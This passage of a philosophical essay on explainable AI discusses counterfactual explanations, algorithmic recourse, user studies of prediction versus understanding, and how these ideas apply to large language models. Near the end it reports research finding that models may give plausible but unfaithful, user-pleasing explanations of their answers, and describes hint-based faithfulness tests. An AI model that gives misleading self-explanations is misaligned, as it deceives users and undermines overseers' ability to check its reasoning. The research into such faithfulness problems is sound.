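Buijsman's condition is too strict for some purposes. Suppose the applicant who was told that her income was £30,000 actually earns £45,000. She can see that the bank has the wrong figure and that the figure mattered. This gives her good grounds to contest the decision without knowing what the model would do with any other income.

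### Changing the record and changing the world

Someone who has generalized perfectly can still make a second mistake, which is to confuse "if my record showed a higher salary" with "if I earned a higher salary." The first is about the model's input, but an actual raise would affect other things in Lena's life too.

Karimi and colleagues suppose that people who hope to buy a home save 30% of their salary. Lena's balance then follows the rule

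balance = 0.3 × salary + U,

where U stands for everything else that affects her savings. At present 0.3 × 75,000 is $22,500, so U is $2,500. If her salary rises to $85,000, her balance rises to $28,000, and her score is 85 + 140 − 225 = 0. A raise of $10,000 gets her the loan. The counterfactual about salary, which holds her balance fixed, would have told her to find $25,000.

The advice in that example took too much effort to follow, but such advice can also fail completely. In another example from the same paper, a farming team uses a model to predict the yield of a rice paddy, and the team's main choice is the paddy's location. A counterfactual might recommend higher ground. But a paddy 100 metres higher is about 1°C colder on average, and the lower temperature may leave the predicted yield unchanged.

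Karimi and colleagues prove that a person who changes only the features a counterfactual mentions can, in general, be sure of reaching the situation it describes only if those features don't affect any others. In Lena's example, the bank balance meets this condition because saving more doesn't raise her salary, but her salary does not meet it. Karimi and colleagues propose that a program should search for the easiest set of *actions* and work out all the consequences of each before consulting the model. The literature calls this kind of help algorithmic recourse.

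The obvious difficulty is finding out what affects what. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model. It also describes a method that finds recourse with high probability using only the causal graph, a diagram of which features influence which, without formulas. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) concludes that explaining a decision and recommending an action require different levels of causal knowledge.

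Páez cites Karimi and colleagues to support his thesis because people who follow counterfactual explanations evidently lack wider knowledge they need. But the knowledge they lack is about how salaries relate to savings, or altitude to temperature. Lena could know the lender's formula by heart and still think she needed a $25,000 raise. A surrogate tree wouldn't help her either, because it doesn't show causes. Páez replies that surrogates at least give people correlations to investigate as a first step, but so do counterfactuals. Karimi and colleagues' result is a good reason to teach people about the world in which they will act, but it doesn't favor global explanations over local ones.

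### Acting "rather than merely understand"

Wachter and colleagues defend their method's treatment of features as independent. Counterfactuals can help people check their data for mistakes, and if a clerk has typed Lena's salary wrongly, correcting it will not alter her recorded balance, so it is right to change one entry and hold the rest fixed. They also doubt that a company could build an accurate causal model of, say, age, weight and number of pregnancies and then explain it to a lay audience. They concede that hidden links between features can make a counterfactual a poor guide to future behaviour, as when someone raises her income by changing careers. A lender could partly address this by promising the loan to anyone who meets the stated terms within a set period, which would also protect applicants if the lender replaced its model in the meantime.

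Wachter and colleagues describe explanations as a means to help a person "*act* rather than merely understand", and Páez accuses them of separating understanding from use. Their phrase does suggest that separation, which makes little sense on the pragmatic account, because someone who can act on correct what-if inferences understands the thing to that extent. However, the first of their three aims for explanations is to help a person understand why the model reached its decision. The other two are to give her grounds to contest it and to show her what to change.

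They also accept that counterfactuals may not be enough when people need to know how a system works, and that counterfactuals do not provide the statistical evidence needed to assess a model for racial bias. So they differ from Páez less than the slogan suggests. They think a person can learn something worthwhile about one decision without understanding the whole model, and Lena's example supports this view, provided she knows which features are linked.

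### What people learn from local explanations

If Páez is right, people who see only local explanations should be bad at predicting what a model will do next. His main evidence is the experiment on heat maps by Alqaraawi and colleagues, in which 64 people predicted whether a neural network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. With each photograph, they saw 12 similar ones and learned how the network had done on them: it had recognised the animal in six, missed it in three and wrongly reported it in three. Half the participants also saw heat maps of these examples. Participants earned £8 plus 50 pence for each correct answer.

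Participants with heat maps were right 60.7% of the time, and those without them 55.1%. That is about 8.5 photographs out of 14 against 7.7, where random guessing would average 7. Páez fairly quotes the researchers' conclusion that the maps gave "very limited help" with new images, but he doesn't mention the gain, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). The maps did draw participants' attention to specific image features that the network was sensitive to.

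Participants saw maps only for the 12 examples and had to predict the network's result for a new photograph without one. This required them to generalize, which explanations of single cases do little to support. The experiment did not measure how well they understood the network's decision about any of the 12 examples. It also had no group that saw a surrogate tree, so it can't show that global explanations would have done better, although Alqaraawi and colleagues recommend looking beyond explanations of single cases.

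The second study Páez relies on fits his argument less well. In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) studied a system that advises people on managing their diabetes. Páez introduces the study as a test of global methods and says that it found counterfactuals ineffective. The paper compares rule-based and example-based versions of what it calls contrastive explanations, which address why the system gave one piece of advice and not another. An example need not state the smallest change that would have altered the advice, so the study is only indirect evidence about the counterfactuals that Wachter and colleagues propose.

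Participants took two tests of understanding, identifying the factor that had decided the system's advice in a given situation and predicting its advice in new situations. Páez reports that rules improved performance on the first test but not the second, and that the other style improved neither. The first test is closer to understanding a single decision, and people could pass it without being able to predict the system's advice. This is difficult to reconcile with the claim that they first need a working grasp of the whole model. The second test poses a different problem for Páez, because stating a rule did not help people predict the advice either.

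Páez also cites an experiment that Lim, Dey and Avrahami published in 2009. On his reading, people understood and trusted a system more when they saw decision rules taken from a tree than when they saw counterfactual explanations. Buijsman bases his middle position on the same evidence. But the paper is titled *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems*, and a why-not explanation, which tells people why a system did not do something else, is closely related to a counterfactual. The study may well show that rules help more, but it would be odd to cite it as evidence that counterfactual explanations don't help.

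Feature weights have done better in at least one large set of experiments. Alqaraawi and colleagues report that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested 1,250 lay people, who estimated a model's output more accurately when it used two features instead of eight and they could see the weights. The model was linear, like Lena's, so participants could calculate its output by multiplying and adding. Nobody could do this with LIME's weights for a deep network, because those weights hold only near one case. However, Lai and Tan found that highlighting words in a review made people trust the predictions of a model that detects deceptive reviews more, even when the experimenters had picked the words at random.

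This is little evidence for a field that produces so many methods. Keane and colleagues counted 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations and found that only 36 (31%) included a test with users. Páez uses this figure to argue that developers have shown little interest in whether lay people understand their tools.

More recent work is mostly discouraging. Vlases and Morrison (2026) say that user studies repeatedly find the available explanations ineffective in practice. They cite Spitzer and colleagues (2025) for the finding that people often ignore explanations, misread them, or use them to confirm what the AI has told them instead of checking it, and Suh and colleagues (2025) for the point that tests with real users remain limited. This evidence is about explanations in general, and Vlases and Morrison add no user data of their own, so it doesn't show whether counterfactuals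 do better or worse than feature weights. If they are right that people often receive an explanation that answers a different question from theirs, switching to global explanations would not necessarily solve the problem.

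## Whether successful prediction is enough for understanding

Many experiments on explanations, including the one with heat maps, ask people to predict what a model will do. This is a sensible test on the pragmatic account, because someone who can predict which label the diabetes forest will give understands the forest at least to that extent. The objection is that people can predict well without understanding what they are predicting. Páez measures understanding by successful use, but he has also argued that grasping what a model does is not enough.

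### Luck, memory and a wrong picture

Suppose Ben, Clara and David each predict the forest's labels for 20 patients and get 18 right. Ben tossed a coin. Clara used to file the clinic's records and remembers the labels these patients received. David believes the forest labels people high risk if their medical records are long. The forest doesn't use record length, but older patients with high cholesterol tend to have long records, so David is usually right.

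Tossing a coin gives 18 or more correct answers out of 20 about once in 5,000 tries, so a second set of patients would almost certainly expose Ben's guessing. Clara would fail on patients she has never come across, and she could not memorise every possible record, because there would be about 4 × 10¹¹⁵ of them even if each of the forest's 384 features had only two possible values. Anyone who can predict the forest's labels for arbitrary new records must have learned some pattern in how it assigns them.

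Testing more typical patients would not reveal that David has only picked up a pattern. Revealing this takes an unusual patient, such as a young footballer with a long record of sports injuries, for whom David would predict "high risk" and the forest would predict "low risk". Speith and colleagues propose using a range of altered cases to address lucky guessing, but this works for David only if the alterations separate the feature he relies on from those the forest uses.

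Speith and colleagues compare predicting to the lowest rung of Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's "ladder of causation", which is association, or knowing which things tend to occur together. The next rung is knowing what will happen if one changes something, and the highest is knowing what would have happened if things had been different. People can reach the lowest rung just by watching inputs and outputs, and David has not got beyond it.

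### What a thing is for and how it works

In 2019 Páez had a related worry about what he called functional understanding, a term he took from Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld. Their *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding* distinguishes mechanistic understanding, which explains why something happens by its parts and immediate causes, from functional understanding, which explains it by purposes and goals. An alarm clock beeps because a circuit has connected its buzzer to a power source, and also to wake its owner. A fawn has white spots because of its genes, and also because spots hide it from predators on sun-flecked ground.

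Functional understanding is useful because it does not require knowing the mechanism. In an example Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld borrow from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, someone who recognises an unfamiliar object as an alarm clock can predict that pressing certain buttons now will produce a loud noise in a few hours, without knowing anything about its electronics. The prediction depends on the clock working as its designer intended.

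The way people understand something also affects which new cases they treat as similar. In an experiment by Lombrozo and Gwynne that Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld describe, people read about an invented plant, the narp. A gene causes its speckled pattern, which attracts butterflies that pollinate it. When asked why narps are speckled, people could mention the gene, the butterflies or both. They then learned something new about the pattern, such as that it has high contrast, and judged whether this would also be true of other speckled plants. Those who had mentioned the butterflies were more likely than others to extend the new fact to a plant that attracts butterflies, and less likely to extend it to a plant with the same gene. Similarly, a patient who thinks of the forest only as "the program that finds diabetes" might expect another hospital's program to give her the same label, although its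 developers may have used different data and features.

Páez applies the distinction to opaque models. He thinks that anyone who aims only for functional understanding has accepted the black box and trusts it "as one trusts a reliable oracle". His main argument concerns dataset shift, in which the data a model receives in use comes to differ from its training data. Because this can happen, past accuracy does not show whether a model has found patterns that will last.

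The diabetes forest could easily have this problem. Suppose the clinic switches to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, but the forest still uses codes from the ninth. New records no longer contain those codes, so the forest misses many patients it would once have labelled high risk. A nurse who knows which codes the forest uses could have predicted this failure on the day of the switch, but a colleague who knows only that it identifies people likely to have diabetes would keep expecting it to do so.

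Páez also argues that designers of functional explanations are likely to tailor them to what users want to hear, and so to oversimplify. He adds that if an output harms somebody, a court deciding who is to blame needs to know why the model produced that output, which the model's record of accuracy does not show. He accepts that the owners and users, but not the developers, of a program that recommends books or films may be content with functional understanding, because its mistakes do little harm.

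### A tension in Páez's account

These arguments are in tension with Páez's later work. In the paper on toy surrogates, Páez says that a surrogate relates to the model only at the "computational level", a term from the neuroscientist David Marr. A description at this level covers which function a system computes, but not the steps it follows or the hardware that carries them out. A surrogate tree for the forest therefore describes only which outputs go with which inputs. In 2019 Páez classed methods that "focus only on covariations between inputs and decisions" as functional, and ranked the understanding they give below a grasp of how the model works.

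The tension comes partly from two meanings of "functional understanding". Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld use it to mean understanding what a thing is for, while Páez also includes knowledge of how a model's outputs depend on its inputs, which a person can have without knowing the model's purpose. If the nurse knows only the forest's purpose, she has to predict its labels by guessing who is likely to have diabetes. The forest predicts diabetes so poorly that she will often get its labels wrong. A colleague with a faithful tree knows which features affect the labels, and can predict them whether they are right or wrong.

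Páez can therefore keep performance as his test and still rank the tree above knowledge of the purpose, since the tree leads to better predictions. But he cannot use the 2019 arguments to show that people need to know a model's inner workings. To foresee the trouble with the new codes, the nurse's colleague needs to know one fact about the inputs, but not how many trees the forest has or how it combines their labels. A surrogate would not necessarily supply that fact either, because the question "Does the record show high cholesterol?" looks the same on the clinic's diagram whichever edition the codes come from.

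His ranking also undervalues knowledge of purpose. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld point out that knowing what an alarm clock is for lets us judge whether it has done its job well, while a causal process alone gives us no such standard. Someone who could predict every label without knowing that "high risk" refers to diabetes could not tell when a label was wrong.

### Twenty-five ways to rank a feed

Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test of prediction by lay people, reported in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*. They propose that people can predict an algorithm accurately if and only if it meets three criteria, whatever its complexity. For each criterion, the table gives an example of an algorithm that fails only that one.

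| Criterion | Meaning | Algorithm that fails only this one |
|---|---|---|
| Available | The idea behind the algorithm comes easily to mind | Ranks posts by the share of commas in their punctuation |
| Compact | People can think of the algorithm's behaviour as a single idea | Puts well-written posts first or last, depending on how many likes they have |
| Aligned | The person and the algorithm apply the idea in the same way | Ranks posts by likes, but randomly swaps some of them |

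Popowski and colleagues derive the criteria from three steps in forming a mental model. A person has to recognise what the system responds to, combine this into a coherent picture, and apply the picture to new cases. Each criterion is meant to make one step possible. Compactness depends on the person, since an expert can see one idea where a beginner sees many. A doctor, for example, may sum up a cluster of symptoms as a single disorder.

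They tested the theory on 1,250 people in the United States, about 50 for each of 25 algorithms that ranked political posts from Twitter/X. Each participant first studied a feed of at least 12 posts, half from the top of the ranking and half from the bottom, and tried to work out, without any explanation, how the algorithm had ordered them. In each of ten practice questions, participants then saw two new posts, said which one the algorithm would rank higher, and learned whether they were right. They answered 30 more questions without feedback and described in their own words how they thought the algorithm worked. Participants earned ten cents for each correct answer beyond the fifteenth.

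Five algorithms met all three criteria. They ranked posts by likes, date, severe toxicity, how factual the posts sounded and writing quality. Participants were right about these 85% of the time and about the other twenty 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Their accuracy was at least 79.6% on each of the five and at most 61.6% on each of the others. No criterion had a statistically significant effect alone or in a pair, but the combination of all three did.

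### Right answers from wrong pictures

Popowski and colleagues also scored how well each participant's description matched the real algorithm, from 0 (no match) to 3 (complete match). This score bears directly on the sufficiency objection because it measures whether participants' picture of the algorithm was correct, separately from how well they predicted.

People with a complete match predicted 97.5% of the test pairs correctly, and those with a strong match 90%. A completely wrong picture gave an average of 55%. Once people had found the right idea they rarely had trouble applying it, but few found it. Only 133 of the 1,250 had a strong or complete match, and 125 of these were among the roughly 250 people who saw an algorithm that met all three criteria. (The paper gives this share as 61%, but its own counts make it about half.)

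However, 8% of all participants, or about 100 people, scored 80% or more with a weak match or none. They can't all have been lucky, since only about one person in 1,400 would score that high by guessing on all 30 questions. Because only 133 people had a good match, at least four in ten of those who scored 80% or more had a weak match or none. A high score in this experiment was therefore weak evidence that someone knew what the algorithm was doing.

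Most of these people seem to have been in David's position. One participant's algorithm ranked posts by a formula that combined likes, retweets and views. She put the shorter post on top each time and got 87% right. Two others, whose algorithm counted words such as "I" and "we", got near-perfect scores by ranking posts that were 15 to 17 days old lower. When the algorithm ranked posts by likes, many people wrongly thought that replies, retweets and views also counted. In the pairs they saw, ranking by any one of these would always have given the same answer as ranking by likes.

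An earlier version of the study shows that such success can be fragile. One of its algorithms divided likes by views, and participants predicted its output more accurately than the theory implied they could, even though their descriptions of it were mostly unrelated to that ratio. When Popowski and colleagues ran a follow-up with the same algorithm but with posts chosen to remove the accidental correlations, accuracy fell. Dataset shift would affect someone like David in the same way. The result supports Páez's worry about people who know only which inputs have so far gone with which outputs.

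### How far the result reaches

Popowski and colleagues decided themselves which algorithms met which criteria, and treated each criterion as either met or not, though they accept that real algorithms lie on a spectrum. They call some of their algorithms "quite contrived", because nobody would build a useful one that fails all three criteria. They also dropped the ratio of likes to views from the main experiment because it was too closely correlated with other features and because a formula with two features is hard to classify as compact or not. These are fair reasons, but the clean separation between the two groups partly results from the choice of algorithms. The statistical analysis allows for differences between participants but not between algorithms, so it can't show how well the theory would do on 25 new ones.

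The third criterion is also close to circular. If an algorithm applies an idea just as a person would, and the person has the idea in mind, we would expect her to predict the output. Even someone who knew the rule for the noisy likes algorithm would be wrong about the randomly swapped posts, so low scores on that algorithm do not show a lack of understanding.

The questions were easier than the ones people face in ordinary life. Each pair contained one post from the top eighth of the ranking and one from the bottom eighth, and all the posts were about politics, which made differences in tone or quality stand out. None of the algorithms was personalised, whereas most commercial feeds are.

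### Whether lay people need a simplified model

Even with these limits, the experiment counts against the view that people can understand a complex model only if someone builds them a simpler one. A neural network scored severe toxicity, and a large language model rated factual tone and writing quality. Participants could not have followed either model's computation, and they had no decision tree or checklist. After seeing a few dozen posts, they still predicted each of these rankings at least about 80% of the time. Hardly anyone worked out the ranking by number of commas, though counting commas is a far simpler computation.

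Páez can reply that these people did use a simple model. A participant who thinks "the nastiest posts go to the top" has a model that, like a toy surrogate, describes the network's behaviour but nothing about how it works. She formed it from ideas she already had, so no developer had to supply it. Surrogates are therefore one way for people to get a simple model, and are unnecessary when a familiar idea fits well enough.

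The diabetes forest is not such a case. "People who probably have diabetes" is a familiar idea, but the forest's labels match it so poorly that a patient who relied on the idea would often predict the wrong label. In Popowski and colleagues' terms, the forest is not aligned with the idea its users would naturally use. Its actual behavior depends on hundreds of features in many trees and is unlikely to be compact for anybody.

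Moreover, the participants had to *discover* each rule from examples, which is harder than following a rule one has been told. The algorithm that reverses its preference for good writing can be written as a tree that checks only whether a post has more likes than the median. If it does, the tree puts the worse writing first, and otherwise the better. This tree would have perfect fidelity, and most people could probably follow it, although almost nobody found the rule unaided. Popowski and colleagues suggest that designers can make an unfamiliar idea available by explaining it, but they did not test this. Surrogates could therefore still be useful where familiar ideas fail, and the experiment gives no reason to think that people could not use them there.

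### Predicting an output and distrusting it

A person can predict a model's output exactly and still not notice that it is wrong. To know when to distrust the output, she has to compare it with what she believes is the correct answer, which requires knowledge of the world as well as of the model.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) showed that information that helps people predict a model's output can make them worse at catching its mistakes. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. They predicted its output best when it used only two features and they could see the weights. But seeing the weights made them worse at noticing and correcting large mistakes, such as an inflated price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded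 them. For a buyer, or a doctor who has to decide whether to overrule a label, catching mistakes matters more than predicting the model's output.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether five explanation methods help people predict a model's output on text and on data in tables. People predicted the output for new inputs in one kind of test and for altered versions of inputs they had seen in the other. The explanations clearly improved predictions in very few cases. LIME helped with data in tables, and a method that shows people similar examples helped with altered inputs.

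Later work has not overturned this picture, but it suggests one reason for it. If Popowski and colleagues are right, people predict well when they can make sense of an algorithm's behaviour through one familiar idea, and a list of weights for a single case may not give them one. Their results concern only prediction. They say detecting errors has different requirements, often including some knowledge of a system's internals, so a person who predicts a feed's behaviour with 85% accuracy might be no better than anyone else at noticing when it has gone wrong.

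### Feeling that one understands

Keil's experiments with devices showed that people overestimate how well they understand mechanisms, which he and Leonid Rozenblit called the "illusion of explanatory depth". Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld report that a possible cause is people mistaking knowledge of what a helicopter or a flush toilet does for knowledge of how it works. Alter, Oppenheimer and Zemla found some support for this explanation in 2010. The illusion was stronger in people who were thinking more abstractly, which goes with thinking about functions.

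If this is right, opaque models are likely to produce the illusion, because their purposes are usually easy to state. A patient who hears that a program "looks at your records to find your risk of diabetes" has learned what the program is for, and may feel that she also knows roughly how it works.

Some studies of explanations measure only whether people feel they understand. In *ContextualSHAP*, Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025) describe a tool that adds text written by a language model to SHAP's charts, which show how much each feature contributed to a prediction. They tried it on a model that predicts liver disease from blood tests. Five lay people and two doctors rated their understanding from 1 to 5. The lay people's average rose from 1.55 with the charts alone to 2.64 with generic text, and to 3.28 with text adapted to the subject and the reader. Their confidence that they had understood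 the model's reasoning rose from 1.6 to 3.8.

The main problem is that Dwiyanti and colleagues did not ask their seven participants to predict an output, spot a mistake or say what would have changed the result. They accept that the sample was very small, but a larger one would not have solved this. Much of the added text explains medicine, for instance that AST is an enzyme found in the liver and that high levels may indicate damage. Readers who learn this may well feel better informed without knowing any more about the model. In early trials, Dwiyanti and colleagues found that the language model sometimes confused the average prediction with the prediction for the individual patient. They added instructions to prevent this, but ratings of clarity would not reveal any such mistakes that remained.

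Hase and Bansal collected both predictions and ratings of the explanations in the same experiments, and found that the ratings did not show which explanations had helped. A clinic that chose its diagram by asking patients which they found clearest might therefore choose one that teaches them nothing.

The participants in the feed experiment had somewhat better insight into their own understanding. Many who had the wrong idea of the ranking said they were unsure or guessing. But more than 50 people described adding features to their theory when a practice question proved it wrong. They often ended up with something like "views, retweets and the date", without explaining how these combine. Almost any ranking fits such a vague description, which Popowski and colleagues think makes these theories hard to disprove and can leave people overconfident in them.

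### Abilities that would answer the objection

Since people can predict well for bad reasons, a test of understanding should include tasks on which those reasons would fail them.

| What success may rest on | Task that would expose it | Example with the diabetes forest |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | More questions, with each label equally common | 20 further patients, 10 of them labelled high risk |
| Memory | Transfer to records unlike any the person has seen | An invented patient with an unusual combination of conditions |
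| A feature that merely goes along with the real ones | Cases in which the two come apart, and questions about how to change the label | A long record with normal cholesterol |
| Knowledge of the purpose alone | Cases in which the model fails at its purpose | A patient who has diabetes but whose record is nearly empty |

The gap between prediction and understanding is especially clear when someone asks how to change an outcome. If a patient asked David how to get a low-risk label, he would have to tell her to see her doctor less often, so that her record stayed short. The advice would not work, and it might harm her. David could not have learned this from his successful predictions, because none of the patients had tried to change their labels.

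A person could know the forest's label for every possible record and still be unable to tell which labels are wrong. On the pragmatic account, she would understand the forest, but not well enough to do a doctor's job. A patient who only wants to know which habits affect her label doesn't need to be able to spot errors, but she would need that ability to decide how seriously to take the label.

Someone might pass all these tests and still have a false picture of how the forest works. She may imagine one long checklist, when the forest is really many trees that vote. If her picture never leads her to a wrong answer about any record, the mistake can show up only in questions about changes to the forest itself, such as removing half the trees. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski can say that she understands how the labels depend on the records but not how the forest produces the labels. A developer needs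 to understand both, but a patient can do without the second, provided that someone has tested her on more than the ordinary cases that David also gets right.

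## How the account applies to large language models

Páez restricts toy surrogates to models whose inputs are things a person recognizes, such as age, cholesterol or a missed court date. Large language models, the opaque models that lay people now meet most often, do not fit this description. They are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, and they respond to whatever a person types. They reply in words when used as chatbots, and also take actions, such as sending an email, when used as agents.

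### Why no short tree imitates a chatbot

The first question in the clinic's decision tree is whether the patient is over 50. A chatbot's input is a string of words and pieces of words, with no separate entries like age. A reader can learn almost nothing about the reply from a question about one of those words, such as "Is the ninth word 'not'?" Questions about meaning, such as "Is this person asking for medical advice?", are easier to follow, but a person or a program has to read the message to answer them, and such a program is probably another opaque model.

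The output is also a problem, because a tree with 16 final labels can give at most 16 different replies, far fewer than a chatbot can. Fidelity also no longer has a simple definition, because two replies can give the same advice in different words, and a chatbot that draws random numbers may answer the same message differently each time. There is also no agreed range of messages on which to measure fidelity. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan observe in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) that these models have no fixed set of tasks.

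A surrogate becomes possible again if the task is narrow enough. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026) describes a group of 17 language-model agents that each chose at every step to move back, stay or advance. A run of 100 steps took 1,700 calls to the model. To save calls, the researchers fitted a separate surrogate for each way of describing the situation to the agents. Each surrogate predicts the chance of each move from a few numbers summarizing the other agents' positions. One correctly predicted when the model would stay put in symmetric arrangements, but it also predicted staying in group runs where the model moved. The researchers had to revise it before testing it on 44 new runs.

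A hospital could similarly build a tree for a chatbot used only to sort written patient records into high and low risk. The tree would cover only that task in that wording, not anything else a patient might ask the chatbot.

The pragmatic account, however, judges understanding by what a person can do, so it does not depend on surrogates. A chatbot's user needs to predict which requests the model will handle well, notice when it has failed, and reword a request to get what she wants. She seldom needs to predict the wording of a reply, and if she could, she would have no reason to ask. Popowski and colleagues found that people could predict some feeds ranked by a language model, but each of those rankings followed one familiar idea. It is much less clear that people can use any familiar idea to predict what a chatbot will get right.

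### What people expect a model to get right

Vafa and colleagues studied how people generalize from a language model's answer to one question to how well it will answer another. Each participant read a question and estimated how likely a model was to answer it correctly. The participant then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and puzzles, and the researchers collected 18,972 judgements.

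For most randomly chosen pairs, people did not change their estimate. Seeing a correct answer about a television comedy, for instance, did not affect how they expected the model to do at arithmetic. The researchers therefore concentrated on pairs likely to change people's estimates. They also trained a small language model, BERT, to predict when people would revise their estimates, and used it to work out what people would expect of eight real models.

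They scored each expectation as

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where b is the person's confidence that the model will answer correctly, and y is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. The weight α says how much worse it is to rely on a wrong answer than to pass up a right one. With α = 1, a person uses the model whenever she is at least 50% confident, and with α = 99 only when she is at least 99% confident. The scores below are rescaled so that 1 is perfect.

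| Model | Score if people need 50% confidence | Score if people need 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, did best when mistakes carried a small penalty and worst when they carried a large one. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. The ranking in the last column is weak evidence for this, since the scores differ by about one point and come from 500 sampled pairs of questions. The fact that all the scores are low is more informative. With α at 99, a score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the answers that turn out to be wrong. A score of 0.38 means that they would have given those answers, on average, roughly a 60% chance of being right.

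This kind of mistake can cause users of a more capable model to get more wrong answers. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and a second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not simpler single-variable calculus. A user who has seen the second model solve a multivariable problem may give it all three kinds of question. If she asks the same number of each, a third of the answers will be wrong, while a user of the first model who asks only arithmetic questions will get no wrong answers.

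Predicting how someone will do at one task from how they did at another works well for a mathematics student. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) cites evidence that people are good at making such predictions about other people but poor at making them about language models. *Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024) found that people who predict an AI's success rely strongly on how hard a task seems for humans. According to The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, this fails because a model may excel at some problems and do badly on others that look similar.

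The models that Vafa and colleagues tested are long outdated, and current ones get far more questions right, but people's habits of generalizing may outlast any one model. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people a simulated AI that checked grammar, planned trips and answered questions about pictures, with a fixed accuracy at each task. People whose estimate of its accuracy was ten points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate three to four points higher. Within a task, they adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but only by about half as much as probability theory prescribes. Someone whose estimate should have risen from 50% to 60% would have raised it to only about 55%. These estimates, more than people's confidence in their own ability, determined whether they accepted the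 AI's output.

Biswas and colleagues treat judging a system afresh on each task as the rational ideal. That seems too strict, because a system that is good at one task may well be somewhat better than average at the next. But people expect too strong a link. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence that the abilities were not.

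In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI's mistakes on easy tasks put people off more than its mistakes on hard ones. The 577 participants used an AI that drew diagrams and made mistakes 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, on either easier or harder diagrams. People used it less after seeing more errors, but errors on easy diagrams did not put them off significantly more than errors on hard ones. This is in some tension with the finding that people judge an AI by human standards of difficulty, which suggests that easy errors would put them off more. Perhaps people use those standards to form expectations, but simply count mistakes once they can see them.

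A language model's mistakes are often hard to see. According to *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), fluent writing and citations can hide factual errors from the people who evaluate a model's answers. A wrong idea of how the system works makes the errors harder to see. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) reports that users expected the assistants to look information up, but the replies came from training data. Some chatbots do search the web, so whether this expectation is right depends on the product.

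People who overestimate a tool may also steer it poorly, wasting time rewording a request it cannot fulfil. The same paper cites a study of a recommender system in which the users whose mental models improved most were more likely to get the system to work as they wanted.

Better information about a model's abilities might help. *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2026) describes "ability profiles" that predict a model's performance on unfamiliar tasks. A profile is a kind of global explanation, although it describes where a model succeeds rather than how its answers depend on its inputs. It would help a lay person only if she could tell which abilities her request requires.

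### The model's own explanations

A chatbot's user can ask the model why it gave its answer, which the diabetes patient could not do. Afroogh and colleagues call the reply a self-explanation. Unlike a surrogate tree or LIME's weights, it comes from the model itself, in ordinary words, and the user can ask further questions about it. The model may write out its reasoning before it answers, which computer scientists call a chain of thought, or justify the answer afterwards.

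An explanation of this kind is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer, and there are good reasons to doubt that it always does. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) considers it unlikely that self-explanations come from genuine introspection, and notes that a model may give a coherent but misleading rationale because it tends to produce answers that please the user. Asking for an explanation can also make a model's answers less accurate, so the request may change the behaviour the user wants explained.

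Researchers can check an explanation against the network's inner workings, but tracing those takes specialists and succeeds only some of the time. Instead, they often plant a hint in the question, such as a suggestion that one answer is correct, and check whether a model that follows the hint reports doing so. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that stronger models follow these hints less often, which leaves few cases to measure. They quote Anthropic's admission, when it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, that it had no workable test specifically for the faithfulness of reasoning.

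### Predicting the answer to a related question

Counterfactual simulatability avoids the need to look inside the model. It tests whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's answer to a related question, so it is close to what the pragmatic account means by understanding. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out the test in two phases. A model M answers a question x with y, and the researchers prepare a related question x′. A predictor P first guesses M's answer to x′ without an explanation, and then guesses again after reading M's explanation e:

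guess 1 = P(x, y, x′), guess 2 = P(x, y, e, x′).

The explanation was useful if guess 2 matches M's real answer more often than guess 1 does. The predictor has to guess M's answer, even if that answer is wrong. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) therefore warns its predictors that the model makes mistakes, and that they should not expect a correct answer just because a question looks simple.

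Mayne and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, on 18 models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families. The models answered questions such as whether a described patient had heart disease or an employee was about to resign. Each related question described another case from the same data that differed in at most two features. Five language models, some of which were also among the 18, did the predicting. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieved:

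gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 36.5%. Larger models explained themselves better within the Qwen family, but size made no clear difference among the commercial models. Some of the shortfall from 100% comes from randomness in the answers. A predictor that knew one Qwen model's most likely answer to every question would have scored only 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for the model's actual explanations.

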